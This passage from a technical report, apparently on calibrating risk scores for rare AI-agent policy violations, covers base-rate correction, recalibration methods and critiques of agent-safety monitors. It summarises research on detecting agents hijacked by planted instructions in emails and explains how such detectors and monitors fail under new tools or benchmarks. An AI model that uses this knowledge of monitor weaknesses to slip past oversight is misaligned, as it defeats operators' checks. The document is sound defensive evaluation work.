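In the examples so far, the test sessions came from the same traffic that the operator scores in use. Few developers can label 10,000 sessions to find 20 violations, so most published tests use a benchmark where violations are far more common. A score can be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the sessions contain a violation and still be 50 times too high in use.

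As with graders, the share of a detector's flags that are right falls when the base rate does. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which it drops from 89% to 0.8% when positive cases go from half of all cases to one in 1,000. The detector's AUROC is the same in both settings, but its Brier score, log score and calibration error all change, so an operator can't carry those three over from a benchmark.

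### Correcting the odds

Write $f_1(s)$ for the share of violating sessions that get the score $s$, $f_0(s)$ for the share of clean sessions that get it, and $\pi$ for the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a violation at that score are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)} = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the same in the test and in use, only the last factor changes. We can therefore divide by its old value and multiply by its new one:

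$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a balanced test the old base-rate odds are 1, and at a base rate of 0.2% the new base-rate odds are 0.002/0.998, or about 0.002. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.002 = 0.018, a probability of 1.8%.

| Score on a balanced test | Risk where 0.2% of sessions violate |
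|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 67% |

The correction subtracts the same amount, about 6.2, from every session's log-odds, so it doesn't change the order of the sessions, but it magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. Suppose 200 benchmark sessions get the highest score. About two of them would be clean if their true violation rate were 99%, and probably none if it were 99.9%. These rates are hard to tell apart with 200 sessions, but they correspond to risks of 17% and 67% in use.

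The old base rate in the formula is the one the score reflects, which may differ from the share of violations in the data. If a developer trained the score with balanced class weights, the old base rate is 50%, whatever that share was.

*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same correction for any number of outcomes and calls the change it corrects for "prior probability shift". The correction assumes that violating sessions have the same distribution of scores in the test as in use, and that clean sessions do too. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) discusses a weaker condition, in which only the ratio $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$ has to stay the same. Both conditions are plausible if the test sessions come from the operator's own logs and the developer simply kept a larger share of the violations, but not very plausible if researchers invented the attacks and a language model wrote the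 clean sessions.

### Samples enriched with violations

Developers can make the assumption hold by choosing the sample themselves. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars, which are about as rare as our violations. Of their 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were of pairs at war. They recommend collecting all the events and a random sample of the non-events, usually no more than two to five times as many, and then correcting the model to account for the sampling.

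Write $\tau$ for the share of events in the population and $\bar y$ for their share in the sample. After fitting a logistic regression in the ordinary way, the analyst subtracts the following from its intercept and leaves the other coefficients alone:

$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

Suppose an operator has 100,000 sessions with 200 known violations, and trains a score on all 200 plus 1,000 random clean sessions. Then $\tau$ is 0.2%, $\bar y$ is 16.7%, and the correction is ln 99.8, or 4.6. The uncorrected odds are 99.8 times too high because the operator kept only one in 99.8 of the clean sessions. After correction, a raw score of 50% becomes 1%. For a weak predictor, discarding 99% of the clean sessions increases the standard error of its coefficient by only about 10%.

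The alternative is to weight the sessions so that violations are as rare in the sample as they are in use. Here each violation would count as 0.012 sessions and each clean session as 1.2. King and Zeng find weighting more robust when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large, but slightly less precise when the form is right. They also warn that the usual standard errors are severely wrong for weighted data.

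Both methods require random sampling within each group. King and Zeng illustrate a failure to do this by comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients are also people who seek medical care, so a model would partly learn to recognise people who seek care. A developer makes the same mistake by taking violations from customer complaints and clean sessions from the general logs. The score may then reflect what kind of customer complains. Taking the clean sessions from complaints that turned out to be unfounded would avoid this, but the score would then apply only to sessions that someone complained about.

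King and Zeng are better known for showing that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events even in large samples. In a simple model with $k$ violations, their approximation for the bias in the intercept is about $-1/(2k)$. The estimated odds are therefore about 2.5% too low with 20 violations and 15% too low with three. This bias is much smaller than the random error from so few violations.

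### Finding the new base rate

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the new base rate. If 20 violations in 10,000 labelled sessions put that rate between 0.12% and 0.31%, the corrected value of a 90% benchmark score could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.7%.

Labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to estimate the base rate from the scores alone. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a way to do this. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets it out, the method repeats two steps:

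1. Correct every session's score with the odds formula, using the current guess for the new base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess.

The process stops when the guess no longer changes. It is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm for finding the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely.

Suppose that on a balanced test, 90% of violating sessions and 10% of clean ones get a risk score of 90%, and the rest get 10%. In use, with a true base rate of 0.2%, we expect 10.16% of sessions to score 90%. Starting from 50%, the guesses for the base rate are 18.1%, 8.9%, 5.7% and so on, down to the true 0.2%, but reaching 0.21% takes more than 200 rounds. An analyst who stops once the guess moves by less than 0.01 percentage points per round will stop at about 0.5%. Because there are only two possible scores, the analyst can solve the equation for the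 end point directly instead of running the loop.

A more serious problem is that the estimate depends entirely on the difference between the 10.16% of sessions that score 90% and the 10% that would do so if there were no violations. With 10,000 sessions, chance alone gives the estimated base rate a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, almost twice the true rate. Reducing this to 0.05 points would take about 570,000 unlabelled sessions, while 10,000 correctly labelled ones would do slightly better. Small changes in how clean sessions score also matter. If the share of clean sessions scoring 90% is 10.2% rather than 10%, the method gives a base rate of 0.45%. If the share is 9.8%, the method gives zero.

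The method also needs a well-calibrated score. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the score has complete calibration, not a weaker form. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that, even when nothing has changed between the test and use, the estimate stays at the old base rate only if the analyst defines that rate as the average score rather than the share of cases labeled as violations.

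This matters a lot for our four-value score, which averages 0.255% on sessions where 0.2% contain violations. Suppose the sessions in use get exactly the same scores as those in the test. The method then returns 0.255% if the analyst enters 0.255% as the old base rate, but 3.7% if the analyst enters the true rate of 0.2%.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds a prior to the method and updates the estimate as new scores arrive. The prior makes the estimate steadier, as extra sessions with known outcomes would. With violations at 0.2%, though, the scores contain so little information about the base rate that the estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

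The share of sessions flagged by an automatic grader isn't a reliable estimate of the base rate either. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the coffee-ordering agent, calculate that if a grader catches about a fifth of defects and flags 10% of sessions, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. The safest way to estimate the base rate is still to have people label a random sample of sessions.

### Detectors for hijacked agents

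Even with the right base rate, the corrected score can be wrong because the sessions in use differ from those in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measured how much this matters. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, and the detectors are meant to identify this from the record of the agent's tool calls.

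The researchers looked at eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both attacked and normal runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

They then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in five areas, including email, banking and coding. One detector was a logistic regression that used the tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as run length. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the other runs.

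About half of those test runs were attacks, so roughly 80% of the flags were right. For an attack rate of 2%, the odds correction lowers the share of correct flags (the precision) to 7.6%, with about 200 alerts per 1,000 sessions and 12 false alerts for every true one. At our base rate of 0.2%, precision would be 0.8%.

But the 7.6% precision applies only to the test's mix of clean runs, 27% of which were "hard negatives", meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision for other mixes, keeping the attack rate at 2%.

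| Clean runs | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Only ordinary runs | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 7.6% |
| Only hard negatives | 3.9% |

The chance that a flagged session contains a violation can therefore vary by a factor of three even when the base rate stays the same. An operator whose ordinary work looks suspicious, perhaps because its agent often forwards documents to outside lawyers, would be near the bottom of the table. The odds correction can't account for this because it doesn't consider what an operator's clean sessions are like.

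### New tools and new benchmarks

Changing the tools can even reverse the ranking of the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time to simulate tools that were absent from the detectors' training data. They compared the logistic regression with a version that used only behaviour and a small neural network that also used the order of the tool calls.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-alarm rate, all known | False-alarm rate, none known |
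|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The best detector became the worst when about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools, which could easily happen after an operator connects an agent to a new set of services.

The cause is mostly how the models handle unknown tools. The network represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder, but no training run contained the placeholder, so the network never learned how to use it. In the logistic regression, having no known tools resembled a rare pattern associated with attacks. When the researchers held out a whole area of work with all its tools, this added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds of every run, which multiplies the odds by five to seven. Part of the remedy is simple: when the researchers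 replaced a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the network's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% and its AUROC fell only to 0.794.

If new tools add a constant to the log-odds, the effect looks just like a higher base rate, so the method of Saerens and colleagues would probably estimate a rise in attacks even if there was none. Abbasi and colleagues tried a related fix that also needs no labels. It sets a new threshold on 200 unlabelled runs so that the detector raises as many alerts as before. With whole areas held out, this cut the regression's average false-alarm rate from more than 50% to between 22% and 31%. At a 2% attack rate, however, the network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, because a new threshold can't correct how the detector ranks the runs.

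The results were even worse on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of five well-known models. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 there, no better than guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the normal runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. If a score doesn't distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones, the only calibrated forecast based on it is the base rate for every session, but the odds correction would still turn high scores into high risks.

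Hijacked runs in AgentDojo can be detected, since detectors trained on other AgentDojo tasks reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996. The highest came from a detector that read the full text, and it had mostly learned to spot the planted instructions rather than the hijacked agent's behavior. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. On AgentDrift, the same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.999, partly because of another clue that has little to do with behavior. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary runs and only 5% of attacked ones.

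AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of two models. But its flags were less consistent than its ranking. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model and an attack rate of 2%, 32% of its flags would be right on AgentDojo and only 5.4% on AgentDrift. Even an operator who knew the exact attack rate would therefore not know what share of flags to expect to be right.

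The study is limited because AgentDrift is synthetic, AgentDojo supplied only 392 normal runs, and the two benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference made the detectors fail. Abbasi and colleagues also built their own simple detectors instead of testing the published ones. They measured ranking and precision but not calibration, though calibration would not make a score useful if it cannot rank runs in new data.

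### When the agent changes

A score can also go out of date even when the benchmark stays the same. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that quietly stop before finishing a task, which isn't necessarily a policy violation. Its detector records the language model's internal activations at each step and measures how far they are from those in a reference set of successful runs.

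The paper imitates a changing agent by adding randomness to the choices of an airline-booking agent that had always picked the most likely next word. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent, 0.793 for the changed agent with the old reference set, and 0.814 for the changed agent with a fresh reference set from its own runs. This is weak evidence about model updates because the underlying model stayed the same, there were only 150 new runs, and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for a difference of about 0.02.

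When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model to write the simulated customer's messages, the AUROC of a detector that compares the text of runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The AUROC of a detector based on activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. An operator may therefore need to recheck a score when the customers change, even if the agent doesn't.

Refreshing the reference set is fairly easy for this type of detector, because it needs only successful runs. In tests, the AUROC was 0.842 with 21 successful runs and 0.803 with three, and it hardly changed when up to 30% of the reference runs were failures. But a fresh reference set restores only the ranking, not the violation rate that goes with each score, so calibration needs a separate check.

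### Checking calibration after an update

Suppose a developer replaces the model behind our invented agent. Few labels exist for the new version, but the operator can learn something from the scores alone. If $g(s)$ is the share of all sessions with the score $s$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(Y=1\mid s) = \frac{\pi\, f_1(s)}{g(s)}$$

The operator can see $g(s)$ without any labels. Since 99.8% of sessions are clean, $g(s)$ is almost the same as $f_0(s)$, so a change in how clean sessions score shows up within days. The operator needs the new labels to learn how often violations occur and how they score.

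In the original test, 2% of sessions scored 5%, and 4% of those contained a violation. Suppose that after the update, 4% of sessions score 5%. Clean sessions may now score higher. If the violations are unchanged, the group has the same number of them in twice as many sessions, so its risk falls to 2%. Or violations may have become more common. If clean and violating sessions still score as they did, the base rate would have to be about 5.5%, and 55% of the sessions in the group would contain a violation.

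Reading ten random sessions from the group is enough to tell these two cases apart. We should expect five or six violations if the base rate has jumped, but there is an 82% chance of finding none if only the clean sessions have changed. Ten sessions are too few to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 4%, but they can rule out one above 50% on the first day.

The operator can check how violating sessions score by keeping a fixed set of tasks on which the old version often broke the rules and running the new version on them. If this produces 50 violating sessions, the share of them that scores 5% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a fall in that share from 40% to 20% would be obvious. The rate of violations on these tasks is weak evidence of the rate in real use, and simulated tools may change how the agent behaves.

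The base rate has to come from live sessions, ideally from a weighted audit that includes low-scoring sessions. The score predicts only 1.3 violations in the first 500 sessions, and finding none would still be compatible with a rate of 0.6%. The operator can start a new bet against the score on the day of the update, as in the sequential test described earlier. If the true risk is now twice the score, and the agent runs 1,000 sessions a week, all labeled, a bet that the risk has this higher value will typically reach 20 dollars after about three weeks.

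The old version's record is still useful, but it should count for less than its full 10,000 sessions. If earlier updates often changed the violation rate by a factor of two, the record might count as 2 violations in 1,000 sessions. Three violations in the new version's first 500 sessions would then give an estimate of 5 in 1,500, or 0.33%, compared with 0.6% from the new sessions alone and 0.22% from combining the two records at full weight. This requires logging which version of the agent, the score and the grader produced each session's result.

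## Recalibrating a score with few violations

Recalibration adjusts a risk score without changing the model that produces it. It uses labelled sessions to fit a map from the old scores to new probabilities. The odds correction for a new base rate is one such map, but it assumes the base rates are known. The methods in this section estimate the correction from the violations in the labelled sessions, and more flexible methods need more violations.

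It's worth checking the AUROC before using any violations to recalibrate a score, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change how the score ranks sessions. The score based on whether a session mentions passwords had an AUROC of 0.5, so perfect recalibration would only change both of its values to 0.2%, the overall violation rate.

With few violations, recalibration may make a useless score appear to predict risk. Suppose violations were equally common at every score in our example. The correct map would then assign the same risk to every score. But a logistic map fitted to 20 violations would typically make the risks at the highest and lowest scores differ by a factor of about 2.6, in either direction, purely by chance.

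### Shifting the intercept

The smallest change multiplies every session's odds by the same number $m$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = m\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Multiplying each predicted odds by $m$ adds $\ln m$ to the log-odds, which shifts the calibration intercept. We choose $m$ so that the predicted total equals the number of violations found. In the four-value example, $m$ is 0.78.

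| Old score | New score | Predicted before | Predicted after | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.039% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.78% | 8 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 10 | 7.9 | 8 |
| All sessions | | 25.5 | 20 | 20 |

The totals now agree, but the score of 0.2%, which matched exactly before, is too low. An intercept shift can't avoid this because it changes all the odds by the same factor.

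Twenty violations don't justify shifting the score. The shift improves the total log score on these sessions by 0.65, but fitting an intercept to a perfectly calibrated score would improve it by 0.5 on average, just by fitting noise. On new sessions, that fitted intercept would make the score worse by about the same amount. Whether a shift helps therefore depends on how wrong the old score is. It starts to help at about 5 violations if the old score is 50% too high, and at about 110 if it is 10% too high. With 20 violations, the old score has to be about 25% too high, and we can't tell from our data whether it is.

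A compromise is to shrink the correction towards the old score. Let $O$ be the observed number of violations and $E$ the predicted number. For low scores, $m$ is roughly $O/E$, and the shrunken version is

$$m = \frac{O+k}{E+k}$$

This has the same effect as having already seen $k$ violations where the old score predicted $k$. Setting $k$ to 6 suits a developer who expects the old score to be off by around 40% in either direction. In the next table, the ratio of observed to predicted violations stays the same and only the size of the test changes.

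| Violations found | Predicted | Multiplier | 95% interval | Shrunken multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.78 | 0.25 to 1.83 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 25.5 | 0.78 | 0.48 to 1.21 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 255 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.90 | 0.79 |

With 200 violations, the interval excludes 1 and the shift is clearly worth making. By then, shrinkage hardly matters.

### Logistic scaling

Logistic scaling, usually called Platt scaling, can also stretch or compress the range of the scores. It fits the same regression that gives the calibration slope and uses its output as the new score:

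$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bL)}}$$

Here $L$ is the log-odds of the old score. A slope $b$ below 1 brings high and low risks closer together, and a slope above 1 moves them apart. The map can't correct a score that is right at both ends but wrong in the middle.

In our example, the new scores are 0.044%, 0.17%, 0.78% and 3.7%, almost the same as with the intercept shift. Fitting the slope improves the log score by only another 0.04. The slope's standard error is about 0.27 with 5 violations, 0.13 with 20 and 0.04 with 200, so a slope of 0.8 would be clear evidence of a problem only in the test with 200 violations.

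John Platt designed his scaling method for models whose outputs can be any number, but some software applies it directly to probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that probabilities need to be transformed first, for example into log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) tested the method with and without log-odds on models trained after discarding much of the common class. The method severely underestimated the risk of the cases most likely to have the event when it was applied directly to probabilities, but with log-odds it was second only to the exact correction for the discarded cases.

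In our example, mistakenly fitting the map to the raw probabilities would give new scores of 0.10%, 0.12%, 0.21% and 4.3%. The predicted total would still be 20, but the lowest score would double, and the sessions that used to score 1% would score 0.21%, although 0.63% of them contained a violation.

Platt also softened the labels to prevent overfitting. With $N_+$ violations and $N_-$ clean sessions, the fit uses these targets instead of 1 and 0:

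$$y_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad y_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

For our sessions, the targets are 0.955 for violations and 0.0001 for clean sessions. Over 9,980 clean sessions, the second target adds up to one extra violation, most of it in the lowest group, which lowers the slope from 0.96 to about 0.92. With a quarter of the sessions and 5 violations, the slope would fall by about 0.17. Shrinking towards the old score is safer because it doesn't add violations where the predicted risk is lowest.

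### Bias and Firth's penalty

Logistic regression tends to give slopes that are too steep in small samples, in addition to the intercept bias that King and Zeng described. The slope bias is a fairly minor problem for a map with only one input. In our example, it averages about 0.01 with 20 violations and 0.04 with 5, far below the standard errors.

The main danger is an infinite slope, which occurs when all the violations have the highest score. The fit then keeps improving as the slope grows, and the map gives every lower score a risk of zero. If the highest score is 5% and each of 5 violations has a 40% chance of having that score, this happens in about 1% of tests.

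Firth's penalty prevents this. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the analyst maximizes

$$\ln L(a,b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(a,b)$$

where $I$ is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine $a$ and $b$. The penalty removes most of the bias and keeps the slope finite. Unfortunately, it also raises the predicted total by about half a violation per fitted parameter. A logistic map has two, so it predicts about 6 violations when the data contain 5, and 21 when they contain 20.

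*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) tests two remedies in simulations. FLIC keeps Firth's slope and refits the intercept so that the predicted and observed totals agree. FLAC treats the penalty as artificial data and adds a variable that marks those data. Both gave better predictions than Firth's penalty alone, with a slight advantage for FLAC. Ridge regression and two methods based on priors also beat Firth's penalty alone.

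A prior can also pull the whole map towards the old score. Write the new log-odds as $L + \alpha + (b-1)(L-\bar L)$, where $\bar L$ is a typical log-odds among the violations, and minimize

$$-\ln L(\alpha,b) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2\tau_\alpha^2} + \frac{(b-1)^2}{2\tau_b^2}$$

The old score corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the developer sets the two $\tau$ values according to how far from it they expect the right map to be. With $\tau_\alpha = 0.4$ and $\tau_b = 0.2$, our 20 violations give a multiplier of 0.83 and a slope of 0.97. This method is probably the best choice for 5 to 50 violations if the old score was meant as a probability, because an index from 0 to 100 gives us nothing sensible to shrink towards. The developer should choose the $\tau$ values before seeing the outcomes.

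### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so that the map can bend differently near 0% and near 100%:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c$$

The map leaves the score $s$ unchanged when $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains that setting $a = b$ gives Platt scaling. The paper requires $a$ and $b$ to be positive, which keeps the map increasing.

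The extra parameter $b$ is nearly useless for rare violations. Our scores never exceed 5%, so $\ln(1-s)$ only varies between 0 and −0.05, and even a large change in $b$ has little effect on the new scores. A calibrated score has $b = 1$, but if we fit $b$ to our 20 violations without constraints, its standard error is about 22. With 200 violations, the standard error is still about 7. Beta calibration is better suited to scores that cover the whole scale, and there seem to be no published simulations of it with so few events.

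### Isotonic regression and binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into fixed bins and replaces each score with the observed violation rate in its bin. It can correct an error of any shape if the bins are narrow enough, but sessions in the same bin become tied. Ten equal-width bins would give all our sessions the same score of 0.2%.

The new scores can also end up in the wrong order. Suppose the true rates are those we observed and each score has its own bin. Sessions that scored 0.2% would then get a higher new score than sessions that scored 1% in about 21% of tests with 5 violations and 6% of tests with 20. This would practically never happen in tests with 200 violations.

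Isotonic regression chooses the bins with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, so the new scores never fall as the old ones rise. In our example, both methods return the four observed rates. The next table shows the factor by which the new score for the lowest group would typically differ from its true risk by chance alone.

| Method | Fitted parameters | 5 violations | 20 violations | 200 violations |
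|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Logistic scaling | 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Isotonic regression or one bin per score | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The numbers for 5 violations are rough. The table also leaves out errors that a simple map can't correct. Those errors are the reason to use a more flexible map once there are enough violations.

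*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on eight problems, using between 32 and 8,192 cases to fit the calibration map. Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases because isotonic regression overfitted. This often-quoted threshold is a number of cases, not a number of positives. In the problem with the rarest positives, 3% of cases were positive, so 2,000 cases would include about 60 positives. Our 10,000 sessions are well above the threshold but contain only 20 violations.

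*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found instead that isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling with only tens of labelled examples and a very rare class. But it used the recalibrated scores to help choose which images to label when estimating a classifier's accuracy. Scores can be good enough for that without being accurate probabilities.

### Exact zeros

If a bin contains no violations, both methods give it a new score of exactly 0%. In our example, this would happen to the lowest bin in 47% of tests with 5 violations and 5% of tests with 20. Any later violation in that bin would make the log score infinite.

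When every session has a different score, collecting more violations doesn't prevent isotonic regression from getting an infinite log score. Suppose a developer fits the map to sessions with 20 violations and tests it on new sessions with another 20. The lowest-scoring of the 40 violations is equally likely to be in either set. If it is in the test set, the map has almost certainly given it a risk of 0%, which makes the log score infinite. This happens in about half of such tests, whether each set has 20 violations or 200.

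Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana didn't allow predictions of exactly 0 or 1, but the choice of minimum prediction can determine the log score, as before. Moving each bin's estimate part of the way back to its old score is less arbitrary. If the lowest group had no violations when 3.5 were predicted, the formula with $k = 6$ would multiply its score by 6/9.5, giving 0.032% instead of zero. If this puts two bins in the wrong order, the developer can merge them.

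Venn–Abers prediction also avoids zeros. It adds each new session to the labelled data and runs isotonic regression twice, once as if the session were clean and once as if it contained a violation. This gives two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. If the new session comes from the same source as the old ones, the probability based on its true label is calibrated, but there is no way to tell which one that is until the outcome is known.

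For the lowest group in our example, $p_0$ is 3/7,001 and $p_1$ is 4/7,001, or 0.043% and 0.057%. This is much narrower than the exact 95% interval of 0.009% to 0.125%, so an operator shouldn't read the pair as a confidence interval. The usual way to combine them is

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

When risks are low, this is almost the same as $p_1$, which adds one violation to every group. The predicted total in our example becomes 24 instead of 20. With 5 violations it would be about 9 if the four groups stayed separate, and with 200 it would be 204. The method therefore substantially overestimates risk when violations are very few. There seem to be no published simulations of it at these counts, nor of beta calibration or histogram binning.

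### Separate data for fitting and testing

Testing a recalibration map on the sessions used to fit it gives almost no evidence of how well it works. On those sessions, an intercept shift always makes the predicted and observed totals agree, and isotonic regression gives our score a calibration error of exactly zero. Isotonic regression also improves the total log score by 0.92, but fitting four separate rates would improve the total by about 2 on average even if the original score were perfectly calibrated.

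The map also needs data that the score's developer didn't use for training. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain that a powerful model may separate its training cases perfectly, in which case isotonic regression outputs only zeros and ones. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits beta calibration to predictions from the training folds and tests it on the held-out fold, which keeps the test data separate. But if the classifier was trained on the same cases used to fit the map, its predictions for them will look better than its predictions for new patients, and the map will correct too little.

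Splitting 20 violations in half leaves 10 for fitting and 10 for testing. Cross-fitting wastes fewer:

1. Divide the tasks into five groups, keeping all sessions of a task together.
2. Fit the map on four groups, which contain about 16 violations, and use it to rescore the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every group has been rescored, and test the new scores on all 20 violations.
4. Fit the final map to all the sessions.

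Five-fold cross-validation tests the fitting procedure, not the final map, which should be slightly better because it uses more data. The developer should calculate the AUROC from the old scores, because pooling the new scores from the five groups pushes it down. When a held-out group happens to contain many violations, the other four contain fewer, so the map fitted to those four gives the held-out group lower scores.

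*FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-fitting to calibrate the predicted risk that a language model's training will become unstable. Its controller picks training settings partly by this predicted risk, and Hu and colleagues fit the calibration map only to settings the controller would pick. Fitting to the selected options matters whenever a system uses a score to choose. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, each with a 1% risk, and each action's score is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. If the agent always takes the action with the lower score, the chosen actions score 0.75% on average but still have a 1% risk. In the paper's tests, calibrating on selected decisions lowered the calibration error for those decisions from 0.039 to 0.022. Failures were common, though, affecting between 8% and 18% of training runs in one comparison.

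### Recalibration in agent-safety systems

*NEXUS*, which scores an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, fits Platt scaling to 60 synthetic plans. Only about 11 of these were safe, which limits how precisely the scaling can be fitted. The expected calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.013. The paper first describes a split that would leave about 64 plans for testing, but the calibration results come from 128 synthetic plans, of which 103 (80%) were unsafe. At our base rate, we would expect about 0.25 violations in 128 sessions.

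The paper gives two reasons for choosing Platt scaling over isotonic regression. Isotonic regression could indeed overfit 60 plans, but the paper is wrong that Platt scaling had the lowest calibration error, because isotonic regression's was lower, at 0.012.

The reported results are also inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.70, the score alone caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds at least 0.09 to the total Brier penalty. The average over 128 plans should therefore be at least 0.045, but the paper reports 0.041. Perhaps the calibration test used different labels.

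Even if the probabilities are right for the test plans, they would be too high where violations are rare. NEXUS blocks a plan with one critical rule violation if its score is at least 0.75. If 0.2% of plans were unsafe instead of 80%, and the distributions of scores among safe and unsafe plans stayed the same, the odds correction would turn a score of 0.75 into about a 0.15% probability that the plan is unsafe.

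*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses isotonic regression much more freely, fitting a separate map for each agent, domain and type of metric. Each map converts an agent's stated confidence into the score that a language-model judge would be expected to give its answer, not into the probability of a policy violation. The data are questions about medicine, finance and general facts. The final trust score gives this expected score a weight of 0.3 and other checks, such as whether citations are valid, a weight of 0.7.

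Different agents probably need different maps, since the researchers found some overconfident and others underconfident. But the paper doesn't report how many cases were used to fit each map or the calibration error afterwards. An operator who divided 20 violations among three agents and three domains would have about two per map, so nine separate isotonic maps would mostly output zero. Partial pooling would help.

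Sharma and colleagues report that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87%. They measured this on actions already identified as harmful, so the 87% is the share of harmful actions the system stops, not how often a given trust score precedes harm. Calibrated confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally.

*STARS* calls its combined score "calibrated", but it rescales its two risk signals without using labels, so the rescaling is the same whether violations are common or rare. The highest 5% of validation values on each signal become 1. In 10,000 similar invocations, each signal would therefore be 1 for about 500, even if only 20 were violations.

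The method does use labels to weight the two signals and to calculate the calibration error that breaks ties, but those labels aren't observed violations. The target is 65% decision label (0 for allow, 0.5 for escalate and 1 for block) and 35% heuristic adjustment, and the paper says it isn't a direct probability that an attack succeeds. The calibration error therefore measures agreement with this constructed target. On the ordinary test set, combining the signals raised the error from 0.216 to 0.277 but slightly improved the ranking of high-risk invocations. High-risk invocations made up 17% of that test set and 36% of a second one with a new type of attack, so the evidence about ranking also comes from data where high risk was common.

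## Using the score to decide when to step in

Once a score gives usable probabilities, the operator has to choose the probability at which to step in. Suppose that reviewing a session costs 5 dollars and that a violation would cost 1,000 dollars, which the review prevents. If the risk is $p$, a review prevents an average loss of $1{,}000p$ dollars, so it pays when

$$1{,}000\,p > 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.5\%$$

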